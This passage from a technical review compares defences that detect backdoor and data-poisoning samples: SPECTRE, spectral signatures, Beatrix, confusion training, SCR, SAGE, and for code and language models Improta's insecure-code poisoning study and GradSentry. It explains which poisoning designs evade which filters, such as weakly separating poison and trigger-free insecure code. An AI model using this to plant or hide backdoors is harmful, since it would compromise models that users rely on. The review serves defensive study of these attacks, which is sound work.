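An appendix covers nine other pairs of source and target classes. With the one-pixel poison, SPECTRE still removed at least 493 of 500 poisoned images and at least 118 of 125 in every pair. It was much less reliable with three pixels. With 125 poisoned images, it removed fewer than half in five of the nine pairs, although the other two methods removed at most six in any of those five.

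Some of these backdoors still worked after SPECTRE was applied. When the attacker labelled marked deer as cars, SPECTRE removed none of the 125 images, though attack success fell from 53.6% to 34.6%. When marked dogs were labelled as cats, it removed one image, and attack success rose from 53.3% to 66.8%. More poison did not always make detection easier. With 500 marked aeroplanes labelled as trucks, SPECTRE missed 126, and the attack still succeeded 57.6% of the time.

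Hayase and colleagues suspect that in the difficult cases the network merges the clean and poisoned groups in an earlier layer than the one they examined. If so, a better covariance estimate would not help, because the groups would already be too similar in the representations the defender uses.

The defender must also specify the number of poisoned samples. This number affects the robust estimate, the choice of k and how many samples are removed. The experiments used the true value. In tests on three attacks, removing more samples than the true number of poisoned images made little difference, because most of the poisoned images already ranked at the top. These tests do not show what happens when a wrong number also distorts the covariance estimate.

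An upper bound on the share of outliers may be enough for some of these steps. Dong and colleagues note that their mean estimator works with any such bound, though a looser one gives a larger error. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021) presents algorithms that do not need the share at all, but they estimate only a mean, and SPECTRE also needs a covariance.

### A guarantee for normal distributions

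The 2021 paper tested SPECTRE but did not prove that it removes poison. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) gives a proof for a simplified case. In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a shared model on their own data and send updates, not the data itself, to a central server. In the 2022 version, each client also sends the average representation of its samples with the target label, and the server uses SPECTRE to decide which clients to exclude.

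Filtering alone did not protect a model that trained continuously, because some poison got through in each round and its effect accumulated. With 3% malicious clients, attack success on a set of handwritten characters approached 100% over 12,000 rounds under every existing defence tested, including SPECTRE. The proposed defence therefore adds a second model, trained from scratch on the clients that pass the filter and stopped early, before it can learn the backdoor. Whenever the main model predicts the target class, the second model makes the final decision. With 15% malicious clients and 1,200 rounds, attack success was 0.7%, compared with 99.0% for SPECTRE alone.

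The proof concerns the filter. It assumes that clean and poisoned representations follow two normal distributions, and that after whitening with the clean covariance, the poison has a variance of at most ξ in every direction, where ξ is less than 1. Let ε be the share of malicious clients and Δ the separation after whitening. For any chosen power m, there is a constant c such that if

Δ ≥ c√(log(1/ε) + ξ)

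and ε is small enough, the share of poison after filtering is at most a constant times εᵐ, with a probability of at least 90%. For ε = 5% and m = 3, εᵐ is 0.0125%. The number of clients must be at least of the order of d²/ε³, leaving out logarithmic factors.

The proof first uses the theorem on robust covariances to show that, after whitening, the clean variance in every direction differs from 1 by at most about ε log(1/ε). The poison adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line joining the means. Both quantities shrink roughly in proportion to ε, so the poison determines the principal direction as long as Δ² is large compared with log(1/ε) + ξ. The Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result on how principal directions change, then limits the angle between that direction and the line joining the means. Finally, the tails of the normal distribution limit how many poisoned samples can fall below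 the removal threshold.

This explains why whitening helps so much with small amounts of poison. In Lemma 3.1 for spectral signatures, the required shift grows as 1/√ε, so it more than triples when the poison falls from 5% to 0.5%. For SPECTRE, the required separation grows by at most a third over the same range, ignoring the constant, but the number of samples needed grows about a thousandfold.

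Wang and colleagues also show that this guarantee needs both parts of robust whitening. In their example, the clean data has a large variance in every direction except one, and all the poison lies along that one, as in the two-number example. Without whitening, the principal direction can be almost at right angles to the poison. Ordinary whitening gives every direction the same variance, so the principal direction is effectively random and, when there are many dimensions, very unlikely to point towards the poison.

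The theorem covers only the score with α = ∞, but SPECTRE uses α = 4. The theorem's assumption about ξ also excludes cases like the one-pixel attack with 500 images, where the poisoned samples varied widely after whitening. The proof therefore supports robust whitening but does not explain the advantage of the QUE score.

The experiments also used far fewer samples than required. For 32 dimensions and 15% malicious clients, d²/ε³ is about 300,000, while the server used 50 clients per round.

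## Four methods on the same poisoned data, and poison that does not separate

Each method's inventors tested it on data they had poisoned themselves, with their own networks and amounts of poison, so the methods' removal rates are hard to compare. Qi and colleagues ran all four methods on the same poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Each version contained 150 poisoned images, about 3% of the target class, and they repeated every test three times with a small residual network.

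### Results on six standard attacks

The six attacks used a patch, a faint picture blended into the whole image, two triggers that differ from image to image (ISSBA and Dynamic), clean-label poison, and a source-specific backdoor. Without a defence, they succeeded on 89.0% to 99.9% of triggered images. Each cell in the table gives the removal rate, then the clean loss across the whole data set.

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
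|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.0% / 4.2% | 100% / 7.1% | 99.1% / 3.5% | 100% / 0.2% |
| Blended picture | 53.8% / 4.4% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 96.4% / 0.2% |
| ISSBA | 63.5% / 4.3% | 0% / 0% | 91.8% / 0.9% | 100% / 0.2% |
| Dynamic | 87.8% / 4.3% | 30.6% / 5.3% | 62.9% / 0% | 99.8% / 0.2% |
| Clean label | 94.4% / 4.2% | 33.3% / 1.0% | 66.7% / 4.0% | 100% / 0.2% |
| Source-specific | 62.9% / 4.3% | 33.1% / 5.4% | 100% / 4.9% | 100% / 0.2% |

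SPECTRE removed almost all the poison in every attack, and no backdoor succeeded more than 7.7% of the time after retraining. But the researchers probably gave SPECTRE the true number of poisoned images, since its clean loss is consistent with using that number to discard 225 images from one class. The figures for spectral signatures are consistent with discarding 225 images from each of the ten classes. On data without any poison, SPECTRE discarded 1.5% of the images and spectral signatures 15.0%, while the other two methods discarded none.

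SCAn missed the blended picture completely. By the rough limit derived earlier, the two groups would have to lie about 4.7 standard deviations apart for SCAn to detect so little poison. It scored perfectly on the source-specific backdoor, but it also discarded 4.9% of the clean images, which is about 2,400 images or nearly half a class. SCAn may have split the genuine images of the target class in two and discarded the half grouped with the poison, or it may have wrongly flagged another class.

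### Averages that hide two outcomes

SCAn's 66.7% against clean-label poison is probably the average of two runs at 100% and one at 0%, rather than two-thirds of the poison found each time. If SCAn does not flag a class, all the poison in it stays. The retrained networks support this reading, because the attack succeeded 32.9% of the time on average, which is roughly what one run with an intact backdoor and two with almost none would produce.

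Activation clustering's averages of 30.6%, 33.1% and 33.3% are consistent with the method succeeding in one of three runs and failing in the other two. A defender who trains one network would get either a success or a failure, not the average. Spectral signatures always discards its full quota, so its averages more likely reflect partial removal in each run.

### What a partial removal leaves behind

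Attack success falls more slowly than the number of poisoned images. With the blended picture, 150 images gave a success rate of 89.0%, and 50 still gave 69.7%. A filter that removed two-thirds of this poison would therefore lower the success rate by only about 19 percentage points.

The number of poisoned images left behind doesn't reliably predict whether the backdoor survives either. Spectral signatures removed 87.8% of the Dynamic poison, leaving about 18 images on average, and the backdoor still worked 72.4% of the time. It left about 55 images for ISSBA and about 56 for the source-specific attack, but the success rate fell to 1.1% for ISSBA and hardly changed, at 96.4%, for the source-specific attack. Some triggers are evidently much easier to learn from a few examples than others, so a removal rate means little without the attack success rate after retraining.

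### When the groups barely separate

Qi and colleagues also found that an attacker who supplies only data can make poison that barely separates from the genuine samples. None of the four methods removed more than 13.3% of this poison on average.

The poisoned and genuine samples were slightly separated. When the researchers used the true labels to find the plane that best divided the two groups, their distributions on either side of it were visibly different. The representations therefore still contained some information about which samples were poisoned, although a defender would not have those labels.

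The effect also weakened as the amount of poison grew, and the poison was considerably easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images. But using very little poison was not enough by itself to avoid detection. With only 50 images of ordinary blended poison, SPECTRE removed 84.0% of them, and attack success after retraining was 8.7%.

This confirms the warning by Khaddaj and colleagues that an attacker can violate the assumption that poisoned and clean samples are separable. Researchers have mainly responded by looking for differences that a comparison of means would miss, or by changing the training to make the poison detectable.

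### Beatrix and the Gram matrix

Beatrix, by Ma and colleagues, compares how the features of a network vary together. A convolutional layer outputs n channels for each image, and each channel is a small map of m numbers. If v is the table with n rows and m columns that holds them all, the Gram matrix of the image is

G = vvᵀ

Each entry is two channels multiplied position by position and summed, so it is large when both are strongly active in the same places.

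An invented example shows why this can work when the means are equal. Suppose a layer has two channels with one number each. Clean images give (1, 3) or (3, 1) equally often, and poisoned images give (1, 1) or (3, 3) equally often. Both groups have a mean of (2, 2), so their separation is zero. But the product of the two numbers is 3 for every clean image and either 1 or 9 for poisoned ones.

In general, if a group has mean μ and covariance Σ, the average of xxᵀ over the group is μμᵀ + Σ. Two groups with the same mean can therefore have different average Gram matrices if their covariances differ. A single poisoned image looks unusual in the example, but this result about averages doesn't guarantee that it will in other cases.

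Beatrix also computes higher-order versions,

Gᵖ = (vᵖ(vᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)

where p is the order. Raising each activation to the power p makes the strongest activations count for more, and the root brings the result back to a comparable scale. Ma and colleagues began with orders up to nine but found that detection hardly improved beyond four.

With 512 channels, four orders give about 525,000 different entries per image. Nobody could estimate a covariance for so many numbers from 30 clean images per class, so Beatrix judges each entry separately:

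1. Compute the median and the MAD of the entry over the clean images of the class.
2. Accept any value within 10 MADs of the median, which is about 6.7 standard deviations for normal data.
3. Measure how far a value lies outside this range, relative to the limit it has passed.
4. Average these deviations over all the entries.

If an entry has a median of 3 and a MAD of 0.15, the accepted range is 1.5 to 4.5. A value of 9 then has a deviation of (9 − 4.5)/4.5, or 1, while a value of 4 has none. To set the threshold for the average deviation, the defender repeatedly holds out some of the clean images, computes their deviations, and chooses a threshold that lets, for example, 95% of them pass.

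Beatrix decides whether a class is infected by splitting its samples at the threshold and comparing the two groups with a kernel two-sample test. The test measures the similarity of two points as exp(−β‖x − x′‖²), which is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones. If the two groups follow the same distribution, points from different groups are on average as similar as points from the same group. The test does not assume that the data are normally distributed. Ma and colleagues use a version with penalty terms for small or unequal groups, then compare the classes with one another using the same MAD rule and threshold as SCAn.

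As with SCAn, the comparison between classes is essential, because even a clean class gives two groups that differ. The comparison fails if an attacker infects every class. In a test of such an attack, most of the raw statistics were much larger than those of clean classes in other networks, but a defender would need those other networks to see the difference.

Against sample-specific backdoors on GTSRB, Beatrix found 41 of 43 target classes and raised about six false alarms. SCAn found 19 and raised about 41 false alarms. Activation clustering found 32 but raised about 500. The F1 score, which combines the share of target classes found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 91.1% for Beatrix, 36.9% for SCAn and 11.1% for activation clustering. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix found all ten target classes with two false alarms.

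Beatrix's advantage almost disappeared on ordinary backdoors, where its F1 score on GTSRB was 96.8%, compared with 96.2% for SCAn. This would be expected if its advantage comes mainly from detecting differences other than a shift in the mean.

Beatrix also worked with as few as eight clean images per class, and with up to five poisoned images among the 30. Once the network has computed the activations, it takes about 35 microseconds per image, which is fast enough to check inputs as they arrive. The results are good evidence that a difference can be detected even when the means are equal. But Ma and colleagues designed Beatrix for a finished model that may already be compromised, so the results are weaker evidence about filtering a training set.

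### Confusion training

The methods so far let the backdoor form during ordinary training and then look for its traces. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) argue in a companion study, *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, that this approach gives up the defender's main advantage, control over the training. A network used only for detection has to treat poisoned and clean samples differently, but it doesn't have to classify anything well.

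Their method, confusion training, tries to destroy everything the network knows except the link between the trigger and the target label. The defender needs a small trusted clean subset and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way, so that it learns the backdoor.
2. Take a batch of suspect samples with their given labels.
3. Take a batch of trusted clean samples and give each one a random wrong label.
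4. Update the network on both batches, with much more weight on the second.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, drawing new wrong labels each time.
6. Flag every suspect sample whose given label the network still predicts.

The loss in step 4 is

[loss on suspect batch + (λ − 1) × loss on confused batch] / λ

With λ = 10, for instance, the confused batch has nine times the weight of the suspect batch.

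In the stop-sign example, the defender repeatedly trains the network on trusted images of stop signs and speed-limit signs with wrong labels, until it can no longer predict the labels of genuine signs reliably. None of the trusted images has a sticker, so this training doesn't contradict the rule that a sticker means "speed limit". The stickered stop signs are therefore among the few suspect samples for which the network still predicts the label given in the data set.

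The wrong labels must change because a network could memorise fixed ones. It might then fit all the suspect samples too, and the defender would flag the entire data set. The random labels never include the true one, which can push the network's accuracy on clean samples below chance. With ten classes, the defender would then flag fewer than a tenth of the clean samples.

The defender runs several rounds and drops the samples with the highest loss after each one. These samples are mostly clean, so the share of poison in the remaining data grows and the trigger becomes easier to learn. The defender also searches for a second population with a mixture model similar to SCAn's to find the target class, and discards samples only from suspicious classes.

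### Confusion training compared with the four methods

The study covered 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, with amounts of poison close to the minimum each attack needed. Confusion training removed at least 94.2% of the poison in all 20 cases, with a clean loss of at most 3.5%. After retraining, every backdoor succeeded less than 5% of the time.

The table shows the average removal rates for four of the attacks. All four older methods had failed on the two weakly separating attacks.

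| Data set and attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, blended picture | 91.8% | 65.6% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, source-specific | 25.3% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, weakly separating A | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 77.8% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, weakly separating B | 51.6% | 0% | 0% | 90.2% | 96.2% |
| GTSRB, blended picture | 93.7% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 98.7% | 100% |
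| GTSRB, source-specific | 98.7% | 99.5% | 100% | 0% | 98.5% |
| GTSRB, weakly separating A | 64.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.2% |
| GTSRB, weakly separating B | 43.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |

SPECTRE removed most of the weakly separating poison on CIFAR-10 when it used a network with 11.2 million parameters. In the earlier comparison, which used a network with about 270,000 parameters, it removed at most 6.9%. Plots of the representations show that the poison from one of these attacks separates much more strongly in the larger network. Some of the earlier failure therefore came from using a small network, and a defender who filters data can choose any network.

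The larger network did not help every method. With it, SCAn removed 93.1% of the blended poison, up from none, but it removed none of the source-specific poison, all of which it had caught before. Mostly the same researchers ran both studies on the same data set, so the result of one test of SCAn on CIFAR-10 is evidently a poor predictor of the next.

SPECTRE removed none of the source-specific poison on GTSRB in any run, while the other methods removed at least 98.5% of it. The groups must therefore have been well separated, so SPECTRE, which always searches a single class, probably failed because it chose the wrong one. Qi and colleagues attribute its failures on GTSRB more generally to separation that varies from one data set to another.

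### What confusion training needs

Confusion training does not require poisoned samples to lie apart from clean ones, but the network must still be able to learn the backdoor after it has lost the ability to recognize the ordinary classes. Poison that depends heavily on the ordinary content of the image would make this harder. In tests by Qi and colleagues, confusion training removed 86.6% of the poison from an attack that moves triggered images from each class to the next, and 83.6% from an attack whose trigger was a rotation of the image. After retraining, both backdoors succeeded less than 8% of the time. The researchers note that the method has no guarantee and that stronger attacks may exist.

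The main experiments on CIFAR-10 used 2,000 clean images, twice as many as Tang and colleagues gave SCAn. With 250, confusion training still removed at least 84.3% of the poison in every attack, but the clean loss rose to as much as 21.4%. Accuracy after retraining stayed above 91%. Confusion training gave stable results on two of the four network types tested but often failed on the other two, apparently because they are harder to train on contradictory labels.

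On ImageNet, with 1% of the data set poisoned, confusion training removed at least 99.5% of the poison for three kinds of trigger and discarded about 0.1% of the clean images. If all this poison carried one label, it would make up about 91% of the target class, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method finds small amounts of poison. The discarded clean images number about 1,300, as many as one ImageNet class contains. The method could have discarded nearly every genuine image of the target class without much changing the average accuracy over 1,000 classes.

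### Image detectors from 2024 to 2026

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes filtering as a dominant defence before training, often using learned representations. The two oldest methods are still in use, and Tamang combines them in aegis-scan, an open-source tool aimed partly at chest X-rays.

Some newer detectors examine predictions instead of representations. Pal and colleagues start from the observation that a network often still predicts the target class for copies of a triggered image with all pixel values multiplied by 2, 3 and so on up to 12. The basic score is the share of copies that keep the original prediction. It fails when the multiplication washes out a faint trigger, or when a dark object in a clean image remains recognisable. Pal and colleagues therefore learn a mask that covers everything except the part of the image where the trigger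 acts, and they search for the mask and the poisoned samples together. Their method needs no clean data or manually set threshold, and they report an average AUROC about 4% to 36% better than earlier methods.

Other methods return to the two-population idea but first remove more of the ordinary variation. SCR, the 2026 method by Yang and colleagues, does this with a small set of clean images. It approximates each suspect sample's representation with the closest weighted average of clean representations from the same class, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1. It then subtracts this average from the sample's representation to get the residual.

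For example, suppose a class has clean reference images at (0, 0) and (4, 0). A suspect sample at (3, 0) is three-quarters of the way from the first to the second, so it is a weighted average of them and its residual is zero. A sample at (3, 2) has the same closest weighted average, (3, 0), so its residual is (0, 2). The method has removed the ordinary variation along the first coordinate without estimating a covariance.

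A large residual can also mean that the clean images don't cover some natural subgroup. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many samples share. In each class, it fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the residuals, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown shift u, both with identity covariance. It flags a class if the length of u is more than 10 MADs above the median for all classes. In a flagged class, it discards samples whose residuals extend unusually far in the direction of u compared with those of the clean images. A natural subgroup missing from the clean images could still produce a shared shift and a false alarm.

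In tests with 12 attacks, SCR's average removal rate was above 99.5% and its average clean loss was below 2% on each of three data sets. SCR removed more poison on average than eight other detectors, including SCAn, SPECTRE, Beatrix and confusion training. SPECTRE was given the target class and the number of poisoned images. Retraining on the filtered data brought average attack success below 1%.

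These figures come from SCR's developers, who tested it under conditions fairly favourable to detection. They typically poisoned 1% or 5% of the data set. For mislabelled poison with one target class, 1% of the data set is about 9% of that class on CIFAR-10 and about half of it on CIFAR-100. Only one of the 12 attacks was of the weakly separating kind. Qi and colleagues had found such attacks hardest to detect when only 150 images, or 0.3% of the data set, were poisoned. SCR also assumes a single target class.

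All these results depend on training a whole network on the suspect data. Many developers instead adjust only a small part of a network that someone else has already trained. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tested poison detectors in this setting on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the target class poisoned. None of them, including confusion training, removed enough poison to produce a classifier without the backdoor. Confusion training has to make the network forget its ordinary features, which is hard when most of the network is fixed. Saha and colleagues had similarly found that spectral signatures mostly failed when only the last layer was trained.

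*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) avoids that restriction by training a separate detection network on other images, so the poison cannot influence its representations. The defender supplies a few expert-verified examples, some clean and some poisoned. The method scores each suspect sample by averaging the expert's verdicts on these examples, weighted by exp(τs), where s is the similarity between the sample's representation and the example's, and τ sets how strongly the closest examples dominate. With τ = 10, a sample with a similarity of 0.9 to one poisoned example and 0.7 to one clean example would get a poison score of 88%.

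On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of correctly labelled poison aimed at one chosen image, and discarded less than 2% of the data. It was also the only defence tested that suppressed four clean-label backdoors without discarding too much data. Only one method reduced attack success significantly further, and it removed so much data that the retrained model's accuracy fell below 50%. Han and colleagues found that even a handful of verified poisoned examples helped a great deal, and that covering all the classes mattered more than the number of clean examples. But the defender must already have caught some of the poison, for instance while investigating an earlier incident, before SAGE can be used to find more in the rest of the data set.

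## Code and language models

Filters for image classifiers begin by grouping the training samples by label. The training data for a model that writes text or code has no such labels, because each example has its own output, such as an answer or a program. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that the vocabulary of poisoning research comes from classifiers and does not fully suit models that generate text. For example, an attacker might want a model to add insults to its answers, a goal that does not involve a target class.

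### One class for the whole data set

Without labels, a defender can still use spectral signatures by treating the whole data set as a single class, but loses the advantage of testing each class separately. The poison's share, ε, is then measured over the whole data set, where it is smaller than in one target class, and the genuine examples may range from sorting routines to network requests. Methods that compare classes with one another, such as SCAn, don't work with a single class. SCAn already cannot flag either class when there are only two.

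The defender also has to choose how to represent each sample. A language model computes a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) in every layer, so the defender must choose a layer and then either pick one token or average over all of them. Averaging can hide a short trigger. If a trigger shifts the vectors of five tokens in a 100-token program and no others, the average moves only a twentieth as far as those five vectors. In practice, averaging may dilute the shift less than this, because the trigger can also affect the vectors of surrounding tokens.

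Another option is to compute the vectors with a separate model, called an encoder. The poison can't influence an encoder that wasn't trained on the suspect data, but such an encoder also won't have learned to amplify the trigger. That amplification made the poisoned images stand out in the work of Tran and colleagues.

### Spectral signatures on code summaries

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such choices matter. The models read a Python function and summarise it in a sentence. Each poisoned sample paired a function containing a trigger with the same summary, which claimed that the function was safe. The trigger was a fixed piece of code that does nothing, a randomly generated piece of such code, or a change adapted to each function. Poison made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Without a defence, all nine attacks succeeded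 every time.

Earlier work on code changed one setting from the image version by scoring samples along the k widest directions, with k = 10, instead of only the widest. It discarded 1.5 times as many samples as the attacker had poisoned. Le and colleagues treated this setup as the default. For each attack, they tested 28 combinations of seven values of k from 1 to 50, representations from two models (CodeBERT and CodeT5), and two discard rates (10% and 15% of the data). Testing them all took 1,260 GPU hours because each test required retraining a model.

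| Trigger | Poisoned share | Attack success, default settings | Attack success, best of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Random | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Random | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adapted | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

Le and colleagues report an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points over six attacks, but one of the six failed with either setting. The average over all nine attacks is about 28 points. Both averages overstate the benefit to a defender, because the researchers picked the best setting after measuring the attack's success, which a defender cannot do without knowing the trigger. At a 5% poisoning rate, some of the improvement may simply come from discarding more data, since the default discards 7.5% and the alternatives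 10% or 15%. That cannot explain the improvements at a 10% poisoning rate, where the default already discards 15%.

The number of directions, k, mattered most when there was little poison. With 1% of the data poisoned, attacks succeeded 97.8% of the time on average when k was 3 or less, but only 10.8% of the time when k was 10 or more. The mixture formula suggests why. Suppose genuine functions have variances of 50, 30, 20, 10, 8, 6, 4, 3 and 2 in nine directions and 1 in a tenth, and the poison lies 20 away along the tenth. At 1%, the poison raises the tenth variance to about 5, which is only the seventh largest, so a defender who uses three directions misses it. With all ten, a genuine sample has an average squared distance from the mean of about 134, and a poisoned one about 525.

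If 10% of the data were poisoned, the same shift would raise the tenth variance to 37, the second largest, so three directions would be enough. Le and colleagues recommend a small k at the higher poisoning rates, but their evidence is weak. At 5%, average attack success was 75.9% with a small k and 82.2% with a large one, and at 10% it was 90.1% and 91.7%. The confidence intervals overlap at both rates.

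The better source of representations also depended on the trigger. CodeBERT gave better results against the fixed and random triggers, and CodeT5 against the adapted ones. The samples that the filter missed were longer than those it caught when the representations came from CodeBERT, but shorter when they came from CodeT5. Length evidently affects the representations, but a defender couldn't use this effect to choose between the models.

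### Choosing settings without knowing the poison

Retraining a model for every setting takes a lot of compute, so researchers often compare settings by their removal rate instead. Le and colleagues found that this rate poorly predicts how often the attack fails, and proposed the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of the remaining data that is clean. Across all settings, the rank correlation with the attack's failure rate was 0.76 for NPV and 0.31 for the removal rate.

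The two measures are closely related. If r is the removal rate and q is the share of the data that the defender discards, then

1 − NPV = ε(1 − r)/(1 − q)

When ε is 5%, discarding 15% of the data, including 94% of the poison, leaves data that is 0.35% poisoned. For fixed ε and q, NPV and the removal rate must rank settings in the same order. Part of NPV's advantage may therefore come from pooling the three poisoning rates, since the data sets with 1% poison stayed purest and were also the easiest to defend. A defender faces only one poisoning rate, and at 5% Le and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.57 for NPV and −0.05 for the removal rate. That gap is hard to explain, because changing q from 10% to 15% hardly alters the formula relating the two measures.

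A defender cannot calculate either measure without knowing which samples are poisoned. Le and colleagues also describe a signal that defenders can use in practice, if their test data came from the same poisoned source. They measured summaries by BLEU, which scores word overlap with a reference summary from 0 to 100. A clean model scored 17.7. When 10% of the training and test data was poisoned, the backdoored models scored between 25.6 and 26.4. Le and colleagues suggest choosing a small k if the score is far above published results, which they treat as a sign of heavy poisoning, and a large k otherwise.

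This increase is expected because a backdoored model reproduces the attacker's sentence exactly and scores 100 on poisoned samples. At a 10% poisoning rate, the expected average is 0.9 × 17.7 + 0.1 × 100, or 25.9. At a 1% rate, the expected increase is only 0.8, less than the normal variation between the models on clean test data. The signal also requires every poisoned sample to have the same output. A defender could find such poison more easily by counting repeated summaries, or could group the data by summary, which would restore something like a target class.

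Le and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, at a 1% poisoning rate. Raising k from 10 to 50 reduced attack success from 100% to 50% for the random trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for the adapted one, but made no difference for the fixed trigger. All these rates are multiples of 12.5%, so the test may have used very few examples. The NPV for the random trigger was 99.9568% with both values of k, so it did not show which setting was better. It also implies that the filter removed about 96% of the poison, yet the attack still succeeded every time when k was 10.

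### Poison without a trigger

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tests a harder case, in which the attacker adds no trigger, so the attack is not a backdoor. The models turn English descriptions into Python code. The attacker keeps a sample's description but replaces its secure code with insecure code that does the same job, so that the model will write insecure code when a user makes an ordinary request for something similar.

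Improta measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the removal rate R with the precision P, the share of flagged samples that really are poisoned:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. A filter that flags one of 100 poisoned samples and nothing else has a precision of 1 but an F1 of about 0.02.

The best F1 for spectral signatures was 0.34, with the model CodeT5+ and 20% of the data poisoned (240 of 1,200 training samples). Precision was 0.50 and the removal rate was 0.25, so the filter flagged about 60 poisoned samples and 60 clean ones, and missed about 180 poisoned samples. Flagging every sample would have given an F1 of 0.33.

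The comparison is a little unfair to the filter, because its results on CodeT5+ are consistent with flagging about 120 samples whatever the poisoning rate. At 20% poison, even a perfect ranking would then have reached an F1 of only 0.67, while 120 random samples would have scored 0.13. The filter therefore had some signal to work with in CodeT5+, but almost none in the other two models. At the same poisoning rate, its F1 was 0.17 with AST-T5 and 0.02 with CodeBERT, where it flagged fewer poisoned samples than random choice would have.

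Activation clustering reached an F1 of at most 0.40, and in one configuration it flagged 61% of the samples in a clean data set. Semgrep, a program that searches code for known unsafe patterns without using a trained model, gave the best results. At 20% poison, it found 149 of the 240 insecure samples and raised 38 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.70. At 5% poison, its F1 was 0.40, and on clean data it flagged 91 of 1,200 samples.

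A trigger creates a second group because it changes every poisoned sample in a similar way. If each change moves a representation by 10 in the same direction, the group's mean moves by 10. Insecure code has no such common element, because one sample might fail to check a user's input, another might use an unsafe configuration, and a third might leave data unprotected. If 60 samples each move by 10 in unrelated directions, their mean moves by only about 10/√60, or 1.3. The poison still adds variance, but over so many directions that none stands out.

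The choice of representation also made the task harder. In these models, an encoder reads the description and a decoder writes the code, and Improta applied spectral signatures to the encoder's output. The attacker had changed only the code, so a poisoned sample and its clean version produce the same encoder output. The method could separate poisoned samples from the others only if the attacker had chosen samples whose descriptions differed from the rest. Representations taken from the decoder as it processes the code would include the altered part. The experiment is therefore good evidence against testing encoder outputs for this kind of poison, but weaker evidence about representations in general.

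### The spectrum of a single gradient

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each sample separately instead of comparing positions within a class. The score is based on the sample's gradient, which is the change in the model's weights that would most quickly reduce the error on that sample. The method uses the gradient for the output layer, the layer that turns the model's internal vector into a score for each possible next token. This gradient is a matrix G, and to save time the method keeps only the first eighth of its rows and columns.

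The singular values of G, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how strongly it acts in different directions. GradSentry takes the 16 largest and divides each by their sum, giving shares pⱼ that add up to 1. The normalised spectral entropy is

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16

The entropy score is 0 when one direction accounts for the whole gradient and 1 when all 16 count equally. For example, with four singular values instead of 16, the values 17, 1, 1 and 1 give shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and a score of 0.42. The values 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a score of 0.92. Multiplying every value by the same number leaves the score unchanged, so it does not depend on the size of the gradient.

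Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned samples to have higher entropy because the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the link between the trigger and the attacker's output from them. GradSentry draws a smooth curve through the distribution of all the scores and sets the threshold at the lowest point between the peaks nearest to 0 and 1. If there are no clear peaks, the threshold is 0.7. The defender discards every sample that scores above the threshold.

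The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on four question-answering data sets with 10% of the samples poisoned. Three attacks inserted words or sentences as triggers, and the fourth rewrote the text in a biblical style. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 49.8% and 99.5% of the time. GradSentry removed all the poisoned samples in all 16 combinations of data set and attack, and no attack succeeded afterwards. Its F1 score for detection was at least 97.4% on three data sets, but only about 70% to 73% on WebQA, where it also removed 8% to 10% of the clean samples.

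GradSentry removed every poisoned sample at all poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. Two defences that cluster samples, CUBE and GraCeFul, had F1 scores of 50% or less once most of the data was poisoned. On data without poison, GradSentry kept 97.2% of the samples on average, while CUBE kept 73.4% and GraCeFul 79.4%. GradSentry also detected every poisoned sample from an attacker who tried to disguise the gradients, though Zhao and colleagues say that stronger attempts have not been tested.

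GradSentry still assumes two populations, but it separates them by a single score for each sample, the entropy of its gradient. Because the method always treats the high-entropy group as suspicious, poisoned samples do not have to be a minority or have similar representations. If an attack produced low-entropy gradients, GradSentry would keep the poisoned samples and might discard clean ones.

The high entropy may also have a simpler explanation, which is that GradSentry is partly measuring the length of the answer. The output-layer gradient is a sum with one term for each token the model learns to predict, and each term can add at most one nonzero singular value. If the training error covers only the answer, as is common in this kind of fine-tuning, a three-token answer cannot have an entropy above 0.40, while a twelve-token answer can reach 0.90. Every attack in the study added the same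 phrase, with a link, to the end of the answer, and genuine answers to factual questions are usually short. A test with long genuine answers, or with poison that replaces a few words instead of adding some, would help show whether length contributes to the high entropy.

The choice of layer matters here too. In one comparison, the output layer gave an F1 of 99.8%, while several earlier layers gave 18.2%, the score a detector would get by flagging every sample when a tenth of them are poisoned.

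### A constant number of poisoned documents

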